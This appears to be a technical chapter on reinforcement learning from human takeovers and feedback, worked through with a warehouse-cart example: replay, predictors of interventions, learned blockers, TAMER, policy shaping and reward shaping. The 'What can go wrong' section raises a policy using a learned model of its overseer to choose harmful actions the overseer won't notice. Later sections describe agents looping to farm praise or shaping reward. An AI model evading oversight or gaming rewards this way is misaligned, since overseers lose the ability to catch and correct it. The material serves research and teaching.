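Heavy rehearsal can make a system memorise a few episodes. If half of each batch comes from a separate buffer of the worker's 500 steps, each of those steps appears in about one batch in four. Over 100,000 batches on a fixed log, the cart would train on each one about 25,600 times. The steps come from only 50 takeovers, and neighbouring steps look almost the same. Prioritising steps by error can narrow the selection further, and *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) calls overfitting inevitable if training draws steps in direct proportion to their errors. Developers can check for overfitting by comparing errors on rehearsed takeovers with errors on held-out ones. They should hold out whole takeovers, since a single held-out step would be nearly a copy of the steps on either side of it.

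Uneven draws can also exaggerate how common danger is. The jams in aisle 7 showed this for draws based on error, which favour unlucky outcomes over typical ones. Draws based on who was in control are safer if the recorded state contains everything that matters, because squeezing past the same pallet then has the same chance of jamming in either buffer. But suppose the cart's sensors can't detect water, and the worker takes over when she sees a wet floor. Her steps would come mostly from wet days, and a half-and-half batch would make the aisle look wetter than it is. Weighting her steps by 0.1 and the cart's by 1.9 would restore the 5% and 95% shares of the original log.

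Old corrections can become misleading too. A recorded detour accurately shows what happens on that route until someone moves the shelves. Even in an unchanged warehouse, the worker may have corrected version 3 of the cart in places that version 7 never enters. Ordinary prioritised replay tends to favour recent steps because the system has had less time to learn to predict them. A permanent bonus for human steps weakens that tendency. Wu and colleagues' exponential term adjusts to the current policy, but it still adds 1 when the policy matches the human, so old corrections keep extra priority after the cart has learned them.

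The system may also overrate the human actions. The value of the worker's braking step depends on what the cart would do next, and the log may contain no example of that action. If the network's estimate for an untried action is too high, training passes the error back to the braking step. Under Wu and colleagues' rule, that could raise the step's priority and make training repeat the mistake.

Ball and colleagues found that errors of this kind could make action values grow without limit. They addressed this with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network so that no action value can exceed a bound set by the final layer's weights. When they cut the older data for three robot-hand tasks to 22 human demonstrations, the agent with normalisation still did better than earlier methods, while the agent without it made no progress on any of the tasks.

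### The same reward, a different policy

All of these schemes can leave the logged rewards unchanged. If the cart could store a separate value for every action in every state, try each one often enough and fully correct for uneven sampling, what it rehearsed would affect only how quickly it learned.

The speed of learning can still change what the cart does. At the tighter gap, the cart needs to raise its estimate for the detour from 0.40 to above 0.47. Suppose the log contains five detours by the worker, and each time one is drawn, the estimate moves 1% of the way towards 0.55. The cart then needs 63 draws, which would take about 500 updates with uniform batches and about 50 with half-and-half batches. If training stops after 200 updates, the cart trained on uniform batches squeezes past and the one trained on half-and-half batches takes the detour, although both have the same log and reward.

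The difference can grow afterwards, because the second cart collects more experience of detours while the first collects more experience of jams and deliveries from the gap. A neural network also has limited capacity, so becoming more accurate in the situations it rehearses most can make it less accurate in others.

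## What does a system gain from learning to predict its overseer?

Replay changes how often the cart trains on a takeover, but the cart still learns only about deliveries. Developers can also train a network to predict, before each move, whether the worker will take over. Learning to make this prediction can improve the cart's driving, and developers can use the prediction itself to warn someone, block a move or plan a route.

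### Sharing layers with a second task

Suppose the cart's network has a stack of layers that turn camera images into features, and two small output heads that read those features. One head estimates action values. The other outputs p, the chance that the worker takes over. As before, training minimises L_task + λL_predict. The second loss is usually the cross-entropy

L_predict = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

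Here y is 1 if the worker took over and 0 if she didn't. If she took over, the loss is 4.6 if the network had assigned that a 1% probability, and 0.7 if it had assigned 50%.

Each head learns only from its own loss, but both losses adjust the shared layers. Early in training, the cart earns a reward of 0 at nearly every step, so the task loss does little to teach those layers to distinguish a clear aisle from one with a pallet in the way. The takeover loss does this much sooner. Once the shared layers detect jutting pallets, the task head can use that feature to learn which gaps cause jams.

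*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea in this form, although earlier game-playing agents had already predicted things such as whether an enemy was on the screen. Its agent looked at three successive frames and predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Because rewards were rare, half of the training examples for this prediction came from moments with a reward. Such uneven sampling would distort action values, as the jams in aisle 7 did, but the prediction was used only to shape the agent's features. Together with two other extra tasks, it raised the average score on 13 levels of a 3D game from 54% to 87% of an expert human's. The agent with these tasks also needed only about a tenth of the experience to match the original agent's best score.

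Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this than Jaderberg and colleagues, whose agent had no overseer to predict. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, they trained a small language model to predict written critiques of its own answers. A much larger model wrote the critiques in place of a person. The small model's first-attempt accuracy was 88% on a logic puzzle and 57% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 35% and 52% for a model that also received critiques during training but didn't have to predict them.

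Song and colleagues attribute the gain to the scarcity of rewards when a model usually fails. On the logic puzzle, the untrained model succeeded about once in 17 attempts, whereas every failure can come with a critique. Scarce rewards can't fully explain the gain, because on another puzzle the untrained model succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, yet the comparison model still reached 95%, against 98% with the extra task. Some of the gain may also come from the larger model, since a good critique can reveal part of the solution.

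### Blocking actions and calling for help

The takeover head in the cart's network doesn't control anything, and developers could delete it after training. A separate predictor can directly control which actions run.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games. One of the researchers watched an agent play for about four hours and blocked any move that would cause a "catastrophe", such as the paddle going too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. A neural network, the blocker, learned to imitate these decisions and then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours. The researchers set its threshold low so it would block doubtful moves rather than miss a catastrophe.

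Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, where the researchers had deliberately chosen simple catastrophes. The Pong blocker also worked on an agent previously trained to seek out the forbidden area. In Road Runner, where the agent could die in more varied ways, the blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Much of that improvement came from spending 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's training data, before which it had let through 0.002 deaths per frame. A learned blocker can also fail because a policy that keeps trying new actions may find harmful ones that the blocker doesn't recognise.

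Saunders and colleagues doubted that the method would scale, because of the human time it needs:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs as examples. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 is about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that good, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of non-stop watching. They estimated at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, where agents take far longer to reach all the dangerous places.

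The worker takes over once for every 190 steps the cart takes on its own. At 0.8 seconds per step, the worker would have to watch for about five hours to collect 120 takeovers. If the cart needed takeovers a tenth as often, collecting the same number would take about 50 hours. Developers should therefore keep the logs from early versions, which contain the most mistakes per hour of watching.

A system can also use a predictor to decide when to ask for help, instead of using it to block actions. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people working on a total of 400 tasks with an agent that operates websites. They trained language models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the user would step in. Training improved the models' prediction accuracy by 61–63%. In a later user study, people rated an agent with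 such a predictor 36.8% more useful than one without it.

### Planning around a likely takeover

Blocking the next action comes too late if the system needs several steps to stop. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) built a simulated task in which a puck at full speed needs about 13 steps to stop. Before each action, their system uses a learned model of the environment to predict the next several steps, and a group of four blockers estimates the danger at each one. If the danger is too high at any step, a planner chooses a different action.

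This nearly eliminated catastrophes in the two puck tasks and reduced them in three harder simulated ones. A version of Saunders and colleagues' method with the same blockers worked well only where the puck could stop at once. Looking ahead still requires labels, which took three to five hours per task even though the researchers often started the agent near an obstacle to collect examples faster. They also had to know each task well enough to choose how far ahead to look.

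In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) steered a small wheeled robot solely by predicting when a person would take over. To collect the data, a person followed the robot along pavements and took control when it hit or was about to hit something, or strayed into a street or driveway. The log covered 17.4 km and contained 1,926 takeovers in 34,800 stored points. A network learned to predict the chance of a takeover at each coming step from a camera image and a sequence of steering commands. The robot compared thousands of sequences, chose the one whose predicted chances had the lowest total, carried out its first command, and then planned again.

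On 2.3 km of new pavement, the robot drove an average of 87.5 metres before a takeover. A policy that imitated the logged driving averaged 13.4 metres, and one that learned from a penalty for each takeover averaged 2.0. Kahn and colleagues could not reproduce those two methods exactly, but the gap is large. Their robot also had an advantage over the warehouse cart because it controlled only its steering, so it couldn't avoid takeovers by parking.

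### Training a policy on predicted takeovers

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, use the prediction to train the policy. Their system, WHIRL, controls a robot arm with a 16-joint hand, and an operator takes over by pressing a foot pedal. A learned model of the environment, or world model, predicts the next state, the reward, whether the attempt will end, and whether the operator will be in control at the next step. Alongside its usual training, the policy learns to favour actions that score highly on

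J = r̂ − d̂ − 0.4p̂ − u

The terms are the predicted reward r̂, the chance d̂ that the attempt ends, the chance p̂ of a takeover, and the disagreement u among five predictions of the next state. The takeover predictor is a head on a larger model, but training blocks its gradients from reaching the layers that process the robot's observations, so it doesn't shape them. Yin and colleagues also keep p̂ out of the action values, so that the operator's habits don't count as penalties in the task.

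They compared WHIRL with a system that also learned from takeovers but had no world model. Each finished policy then worked without human help:

| Task | Successes without world model | Successes with WHIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Pick up and place an object | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Pull a drawer open | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
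| Open a drawer, put an object in, close it | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

By the end of training on the single-drawer task, the operator controlled 11.3% of recent steps without the world model and 1.8% with WHIRL, a reduction of 84%.

These gains come from the whole world model, of which the takeover prediction is only one part. To isolate that part, Yin and colleagues set the weight on p̂ to zero for the LEGO and single-drawer tasks. The hand then took longer to reach the point where it rarely needed help, though not as long as with no world model. The prediction therefore seems to help, but they published only intervention curves for this test, not success rates. They also trained each system once per task, with a single operator who knew which system was running. The success rates are more trustworthy than the intervention rates because the operator couldn't rescue the robot in the final tests.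 The differences on the two drawer tasks are small enough that they could be due to chance.

### Measuring a predictor of takeovers

The worker took over at 50 of the cart's 9,500 steps (0.53%), so a predictor that always predicts "no takeover" is 99.5% accurate. A predictor that raises 100 alarms and catches 40 of the 50 takeovers is far more useful, but its accuracy is only 99.3% because it raises 60 false alarms and misses 10 takeovers.

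Precision and recall show the difference. The second predictor has a precision of 40%, because 40 of its 100 alarms were right, and a recall of 80%. The first has a recall of zero. In Guo and colleagues' data, about one step in eight was an intervention, so always predicting "no" would be right 87.5% of the time. Guo and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision and recall, and a timing score that penalises early false alarms. The timing score is lenient, because its formula gives 0.68 out of 1 to a model that never predicts an intervention and so never raises a false alarm.

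Developers who act on the probability itself also need it to be calibrated, so that when the system predicts a 20% chance of a takeover, one follows about 20% of the time. If a missed takeover is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the cart should stop whenever the chance of a takeover exceeds about 2%. Inflated probabilities would make the cart stop too often under this rule.

Training often inflates predicted takeover probabilities. Kahn and colleagues filled half of each batch with sequences that ended in a takeover, so the network would see enough of them. This probably did little harm, because their planner only had to rank sequences. If the cart's predictor trained on half-and-half batches, an output of 50% would mean a real chance of 0.53%, and an output of 90% would mean 4.5%. The 2% threshold would correspond to an output of 79%. Developers can correct for this by multiplying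 the predicted odds by 50/9,450, the odds of a takeover in the original log, then check the result on held-out takeovers. Calibration isn't enough, since a predictor that outputs 0.53% at every step is calibrated but can't distinguish risky steps from safe ones.

All of these measures compare the prediction with what the worker did. Even a perfect predictor of her takeovers would flag only 40 of the cart's 80 dangerous moves, and it would also flag the 10 moves where she took over unnecessarily. Developers need the randomly audited steps to measure how well the predictor identifies danger.

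### What can go wrong

The extra task can take network capacity away from the main one. Jaderberg and colleagues trained an agent to also reconstruct its own camera image. It learned faster at first but ended with lower scores than an agent without the extra task, probably because the network spent capacity on irrelevant parts of the image. Predicting the worker could have the same effect on the cart if her takeovers depend on details that don't matter for driving, such as where she is standing. This is an inference from the image experiment, however, and Song and colleagues' model improved when it learned to predict its critic.

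Developers can check for crowding out by training the cart with several values of λ, including zero, and comparing how well it delivers. This is safer than relying on gradients during training. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) recommends ignoring the extra loss whenever its gradient points against that of the main loss. But *ForkMerge* (2023) describes experiments in which such conflicts were only weakly related to harm, and the harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed.

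A predictor can also learn when people intervene rather than what is dangerous, and there is good evidence that the two differ. Although half of their tasks were the same for everyone, Guo and colleagues' participants fell into four groups: some hardly ever intervened, some intervened often, some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, and some made brief corrections and handed control back. People also intervened to express a preference they hadn't mentioned, or to solve a captcha. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor inherits the operator's habits and may need recalibrating for someone more or less cautious, but they had only one operator, so they couldn't measure the effect.

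Such a predictor would raise few alarms at the far end of the warehouse. If the manager used its alarms to decide where the worker should look, the worker would notice even less there. Training only on steps that someone was watching would reduce the problem, and testing on a different worker would show how much the predictor depends on one person's habits.

Finally, the policy may gain access to a model of its overseer. Song and colleagues trained a model that can write the critique it expects and revise its answer before anyone else sees it, which improved its answers for the first few rounds. A policy could also use this knowledge to choose harmful actions that its overseer won't notice, though none of the experiments described here demonstrates this. The risk also depends on the design. A separate blocker can keep its predictions from the policy, while shared layers make the same information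 available to both heads. Deleting the takeover head after training would not remove that information from the shared layers.

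## Can human feedback steer choices without entering the reward?

Yes, a system can learn to predict which actions a person approves of and use those predictions when it chooses, while still learning action values from the original reward alone. This usually worked better than adding the predicted approval to the reward in the small experiments that compared the two.

### Learning what a trainer approves of

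In TAMER, a trainer watches the agent and presses one key for "good" and another for "bad". Each press gives a signal h, and training moves the human-feedback model's prediction towards it. In the simplest case, the update is

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + η[h − Ĥ(s, a)]

where η is a small step size. Suppose the prediction for squeezing past a pallet starts at 0, the worker presses "bad" (−1), and η is 0.2. The prediction falls to −0.2, and a second press lowers it to −0.36. If the model's inputs include the width of the gap, its predictions for similar gaps fall too.

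TAMER agents can learn quickly. Knox and Stone had nine people train agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that the researchers tried needed hundreds of games to clear 30 lines. But most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they thought the agent couldn't improve further. The best methods that learned from the game's own score cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

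*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about the methods used to train chatbots, describes TAMER as one of the first similar approaches. But chatbot training normally uses the learned score as a reward, which is only one of several ways to use it.

### Four ways to combine approval with reward

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried eight ways of combining a finished human-feedback model with an ordinary reward. Two years later, in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), they examined the four most successful ones more closely. In each, β sets the strength of the human influence:

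| Method | Rule | Where Ĥ enters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | Learning |
| Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | Learning and choosing |
| Action biasing | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), only when choosing | Choosing |
| Control sharing | With probability min(β, 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ; otherwise choose as usual | Choosing |

The researchers tested the methods on two standard problems. In mountain car, a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one, and it loses 1 point per step. In cart-pole, a cart earns 1 point for every step that it keeps a pole upright. The mountain-car tests used models from two of 19 trainers, the best and one near the middle. The researchers ran each method at least 40 times on mountain car, with 500 episodes per run, and tried a range of β values. One of the researchers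 trained the only cart-pole model.

A method fully succeeded if it beat both the ordinary agent and the TAMER agent, over the whole run and at its end. Action biasing and control sharing, which affected only the agent's choices, fully succeeded on both tasks. Q augmentation did so only on cart-pole, where it performed significantly worse than those two. Reward shaping helped on mountain car but made no significant difference on cart-pole, even at its best β. Action biasing and control sharing were also less sensitive to a poor setting of β.

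Knox and Stone explain that reward shaping is supposed to guide exploration, but it does so indirectly, by altering the reward. Action biasing guides exploration directly and lets the agent learn accurate values from what happens. (Adding feedback to the reward can also change which policy is best, unless the added term has a special form.)

The difference was larger when people trained the agent while it was also learning from reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) ran 120 sessions, with two of them as trainers. In each session, the trainer trained the agent for ten episodes and then left it to learn alone. Both action biasing and reward shaping helped at first. Within 50 episodes after the trainer stopped, the agents with reward shaping got much worse, and they took about 100 episodes to recover. The researchers attribute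 this to the way action values add up future rewards. A trainer's "good" already takes the future into account, so adding up predicted feedback counts the future more than once.

Action biasing also tolerated serious flaws in the human-feedback model. Some of the models would have made a pure TAMER agent loop forever from certain starting points. Agents that used these models for action biasing averaged 99 to 103 steps per episode, about the same as the 98 to 104 steps of agents with sound models.

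This is good evidence about two small problems, but it may not carry over to larger ones. Mountain car's state is only a position and a speed, few people trained the models, and the learning algorithm, SARSA(λ), used a simple linear model instead of a deep network. In the 2010 experiments, most methods also did worse when the agent's initial estimates of every action's value were too high. For example, if every estimate starts at 1 and the bias makes the cart take the detour, the detour's estimate falls towards 0.55 while the untried gap stays at 1. The human's preferred action then looks worse because the cart has tried it. Knox and Stone got better results by starting with low estimates.

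### Why the influence fades

Knox and Stone wanted the reward to determine the final behaviour, so that a trainer's mistakes would not be permanent. They multiplied β by 0.98 after every episode for both reward shaping and action biasing.

In the earlier example at the gap in aisle 7, predicted feedback of −1 for squeezing past and a β of 0.1 were enough to make the cart take the detour. To three decimal places, the action values there are 0.602 for squeezing past and 0.547 for the detour. If β fades by 2% after each delivery, the scores change as follows:

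| Deliveries so far | β | Squeezing past | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.502 | 0.547 | Detour |
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.535 | 0.547 | Detour |
| 50 | 0.036 | 0.566 | 0.547 | Squeeze past |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.589 | 0.547 | Squeeze past |

The cart goes back to squeezing past after 30 deliveries. Its estimates were always correct for its own reward, so the bias only delayed the choice the worker objected to.

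The same bias has a lasting effect at the tighter gap, where squeezing past is worth 0.47 and the cart wrongly values the detour at 0.40. The bias lowers the score for squeezing past to 0.37, so the cart tries the detour and starts to learn that it is worth 0.55. Once its estimate for the detour rises above 0.47, the cart prefers the detour even without the bias. If β fades before then, the cart goes back to squeezing past.

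Fading therefore suits feedback that helps a system find what its reward already favours, but not a preference that the reward leaves out, such as the worker's dislike of scraped pallets. Knox and Stone call the task reward "flawless by definition", which is true in a benchmark but not in this warehouse. A developer who wants to protect the pallets could keep β constant, but then the worker's mistakes would keep affecting the system's choices along with her good advice.

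### More influence where feedback is recent

A β that only falls is inconvenient if the trainer might come back. The simultaneous method in the 2012 paper therefore gives each region of the task a trace eᵢ between 0 and 1, which records how recently someone trained the agent there. If fᵢ measures how strongly the current situation belongs to region i, then

β = c × Σ eᵢfᵢ / Σ fᵢ

This is a constant c times a weighted average of the traces. During training, the traces for the current situation rise to at most 1. Outside training, every trace shrinks by a constant factor.

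Suppose c is 0.1. If the worker has just been training the cart in aisle 7, the average trace there might be 0.9, so β is 0.09 and the cart takes the detour. At an identical pallet in aisle 12, which she hasn't visited lately, the average might be 0.05, so β is only 0.005 and the cart squeezes past. The method gives up some useful generalisation to avoid relying on the human-feedback model where nobody has been teaching. It also limits the damage from old feedback, which matters because, as MacGlashan and colleagues found, people judge an action relative to the agent's current behaviour.

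Action biasing and control sharing both beat the ordinary agent in tests of this method. With only three runs per condition, the differences weren't statistically significant, but even the weakest condition on cart-pole earned almost twice the ordinary agent's reward. One of the researchers again acted as the trainer. Control sharing switches abruptly between two policies, which makes the agent's behaviour erratic and harder for a trainer to judge.

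### Feedback as evidence

Reward shaping, Q augmentation and action biasing all add predicted feedback to a reward or an action value, so the right β depends on the size of the task's rewards. Control sharing avoids this because its β is a probability, but a developer still has to choose it. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, instead treat each "good" as evidence that an action is the right one. Let C be the trainer's consistency, the probability that a label is correct, and let d be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is

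P = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

With C = 0.8 and d = 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. The formula applies Bayes' rule. An unlabelled action starts at even odds, and each "right" label from this trainer multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so two "right" labels give odds of 16 to 1. A "wrong" label divides the odds by 4, so five "right" and three "wrong" labels also give about 94%.

The system multiplies these probabilities by its own and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the cart's experience gives squeezing past a 70% chance of being the best action and the detour 30%. The worker has labelled the detour "right" twice, which gives it a probability of 0.94 and leaves 0.06 for squeezing past, since only one of the two can be best. The products are 0.30 × 0.94 = 0.28 for the detour and 0.70 × 0.06 = 0.04 for squeezing past, so after rescaling the detour is 87% likely to be best.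 This method doesn't need a β that fades, because the cart becomes more certain as it gathers experience, and its own estimate can then outweigh a fixed number of labels.

A NeurIPS reviewer objected that counting labels still turns them into values. The reviewer is right, but C can be measured by checking the trainer's labels, whereas β has to be tuned for each task.

Griffith and colleagues compared their algorithm, Advise, with three of the earlier methods on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. A simulated teacher gave the feedback, and the researchers varied how often it responded and how often it was right. Advise had the highest average reward in six of the eight conditions, and action biasing did in the other two. With constant, perfect feedback on Frogger, Advise scored 0.45 and action biasing 0.16, where 0 is the score of the agent learning alone and 1 is the maximum. The comparison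 favours Advise somewhat, since it was given the teacher's true consistency while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback.

The results also partly confirm Knox and Stone's ranking. Action biasing had a higher average than reward shaping in all eight conditions, though often by very little. Control sharing did worse than no feedback in three of them. On a larger Frogger board, Advise still helped, but all three earlier methods had almost no effect with their old settings because the human influence faded long before the agent had learned the game.

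Real people have also provided labels for the method. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 volunteers to judge recorded Pac-Man moves, with a pause after each move, and set C to 0.7. Agents trained with these labels averaged 462 and 413 points on two boards, compared with 426 and 354 without a teacher. Agents trained with a simulated teacher's labels averaged only 444 and 372, perhaps because it had only one winning strategy and marked good alternatives as wrong.

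### When the trainer's reliability is misjudged

If the assumed C is wrong, the system gives the feedback too much or too little weight. The table shows the effect for an action with two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones:

| Assumed C | True C | Probability the system uses | Probability the labels justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.55 | 0.8 | 60% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 94% | 60% |
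| 0.8 | 0.2 | 94% | 6% |

Griffith and colleagues tested two wrong estimates of a teacher's consistency, C, whose true value was 0.8. Assuming 0.55 wasted most of the feedback, and the agent learned little faster than it did alone. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning, probably because the teacher commented on half of all moves, so correct labels soon outnumbered mistakes. With rare feedback, the same assumption could hurt learning, since a single mistaken "right" would make the agent certain that a wrong move was correct. Griffith and colleagues recommend the closest overestimate of C, but in a shorter version of the paper they advise only that the estimate be as close as possible.

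The last row of the table describes a trainer who is usually wrong. Feedback from such a trainer is still useful if the system accounts for this, because a "right" from someone with C = 0.2 is the same evidence as a "wrong" from someone with C = 0.8. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) gives a way to estimate each trainer's C during learning. In a test with eight simulated trainers, whose C values ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the estimates all moved towards the true values.

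Even when C is correct, the formula can give the wrong answer if one person repeats a mistake, because it treats every label as independent. Cederborg and colleagues point out that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Suppose the worker wrongly believes that a gap is too narrow and labels squeezing past "wrong" ten times. With C = 0.8, the formula puts the chance that squeezing past is right at less than one in a million. If all ten labels express a single judgement, the chance is 20%. A developer could count repeated labels from one person in the same situation as one label, or ask a second person.

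Counting labels also requires the same situation to recur, and a cart with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replace the count with a neural network that uses feedback on similar situations to estimate whether an action is right. On average, their method matched or beat the alternatives they tried, but only in simulation.

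## Does adding human feedback to the reward change the goal?

Adding human feedback to the reward usually changes the goal, because a system rewarded for approval may earn more by seeking approval than by finishing its task. Potential-based shaping never has this effect, but people rarely give feedback in that form, and it is the wrong form if the feedback is supposed to correct the reward.

### The form that leaves the best policies alone

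Reward shaping adds a term F to the task reward R, and the system trains on R + F. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of F is always safe. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and sets

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Every policy that is best for R + F is then also best for R, and vice versa. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, goes through a proof in lecture slides, but a short argument also works. Over a run of n steps, the added terms come to

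[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, and so on down the line. Only the two ends remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the run never ends, the first part shrinks to zero. The second part depends only on where the cart started, so it lowers the value of every action available there by the same amount. At the gap in aisle 7, squeezing past is worth 0.602 and the detour 0.547. With a potential of 0.3 at that spot, the values become 0.302 and 0.247, so the cart makes the same choice.

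When runs end, the leftover γⁿΦ(sₙ) no longer vanishes, so the designer also has to give every final state a potential of 0. Suppose a jam has a potential of 0.5 instead, while a delivery has 0. At the tighter gap, where the cart jams almost at once three times in ten, the leftover raises the value of squeezing past by about 0.15, from 0.47 to 0.62. That is higher than the detour's 0.55, so the cart picks the wrong route.

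Potentials can still change how fast the cart learns. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the state's true value, since the best achievable value is then 0 everywhere and the system has very little left to learn. Designers don't know the true values, but they can often guess them. In one of the original tests, an agent crossed a grid where each move succeeded 80% of the time, and the potential was the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

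No other form of F is safe in every environment. Some other forms may still be harmless in a particular environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. But a designer needs to know how the environment works to use that result.

### Driving in circles

Suppose three junctions, A, B and C, form a loop, and the cart's shelf is just off C. The worker gives +1 for each step that looks like progress but nothing when the cart drives from C back to A. A delivery earns the usual reward of 1 and ends the run. The last column shows what the cart would get from potentials of 0 at A, 1 at B, 2 at C and 0 at the end of the run, with γ = 1.

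| Movement | Worker's feedback | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +1 | +1 |
| B to C | +1 | +1 |
| C back to A | 0 | −2 |
| One full lap | +2 | 0 |
| C to the shelf | +1 | −2 |
| Whole trip from A to the shelf | +3 | 0 |

With the worker's feedback, each lap gives a reward of 2, so the cart does best by circling forever. At γ = 1, this would be true even if delivery gave a reward of 1,000, because enough laps always add up to more. At the cart's usual γ of 0.99, circling is still worth about 67, compared with about 4 for driving straight to the shelf. With potential-based shaping, the cart loses between C and A exactly what it gained between A and C.

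*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes this problem in an agent that had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. The agent received rewards for riding towards the goal but no punishment for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The rewards came from a program, so an inattentive or inconsistent trainer can't have been the cause.

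### Why human feedback rarely fits

Few people would track their feedback closely enough to make it potential-based. The worker would have to penalize the cart on its way back to A by as much as she had rewarded it on the way to C, and do the same on every other loop in the warehouse.

People also tend to judge actions, whereas a potential is a score for a situation. Giving the action itself a potential does not fully solve this. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two situations and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the first situation leads to the second, the difference between the potentials is 0 (without discounting), so her advice adds nothing to the reward.

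MacGlashan and colleagues found, using a virtual dog, that people's feedback also changes with their expectations. This could help during live training, because a worker who sees the cart circling would probably stop praising it. But a human-feedback model trained on her earlier praise would keep rewarding each lap.

People often give more praise than criticism. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied agents that learned from a trainer's rewards in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. They attributed what they call the "positive circuits" problem to this bias. An agent that gives weight to distant rewards can keep collecting praise by repeating a loop of actions, whereas reaching the goal would end the praise.

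A lower γ makes the loop less attractive, and in the worker's loop, delivering is worth more than circling once γ falls below about 0.72. At γ = 0.7, however, a delivery 40 steps away is worth less than a millionth of its full reward, so the cart would depend on her feedback at almost every step. Knox and Stone later examined reward positivity, meaning how generally positive a trainer's rewards are, in the six experiments of *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), they found that positivity also caused problems in never-ending tasks when the agent's updates were biased towards its local surroundings.

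Constant criticism has the opposite effect. If the cart lost 0.1 at every step, it would lose about 4.5 on a 60-step detour. That is far more than a delivery is worth, so the cart would do better to jam at once.

### Attempts to make any advice safe

Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended potentials to actions in 2003:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The terms cancel as before, except for −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the system has to add Φ(s, a) back whenever it chooses an action. Suppose the worker gives the detour a potential of 0.1 and squeezing past a potential of 0. Before the cart has learned anything, all its action values are 0, so the added potential makes it try the detour first. After training, the learned values are 0.447 for the detour and 0.602 for squeezing past. Adding 0.1 back brings the detour to 0.547, so the cart still squeezes past, which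 is the better action under its own reward. If a developer forgot to add the potential back, the worker's advice would count against the action she recommended.

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to let people supply any reward function as feedback. Their method learns a second set of action values, Φ, from the negative of the person's feedback, and uses these estimates as potentials while they are still changing. Once Φ has converged, the added term equals the person's feedback on average. They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid where the only task reward was at the bottom right corner and the feedback rewarded every move right or down. An agent that received the feedback as plain reward got worse over time because it found a loop that let it keep collecting reward. The agent with learned potentials reached the goal and learned faster than one without feedback.

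Harutyunyan and colleagues also claimed that the best policies stayed the same as long as Φ started at 0. But if the added term averages out to the raw feedback, training on it should change the goal in the same way as training on the raw feedback.

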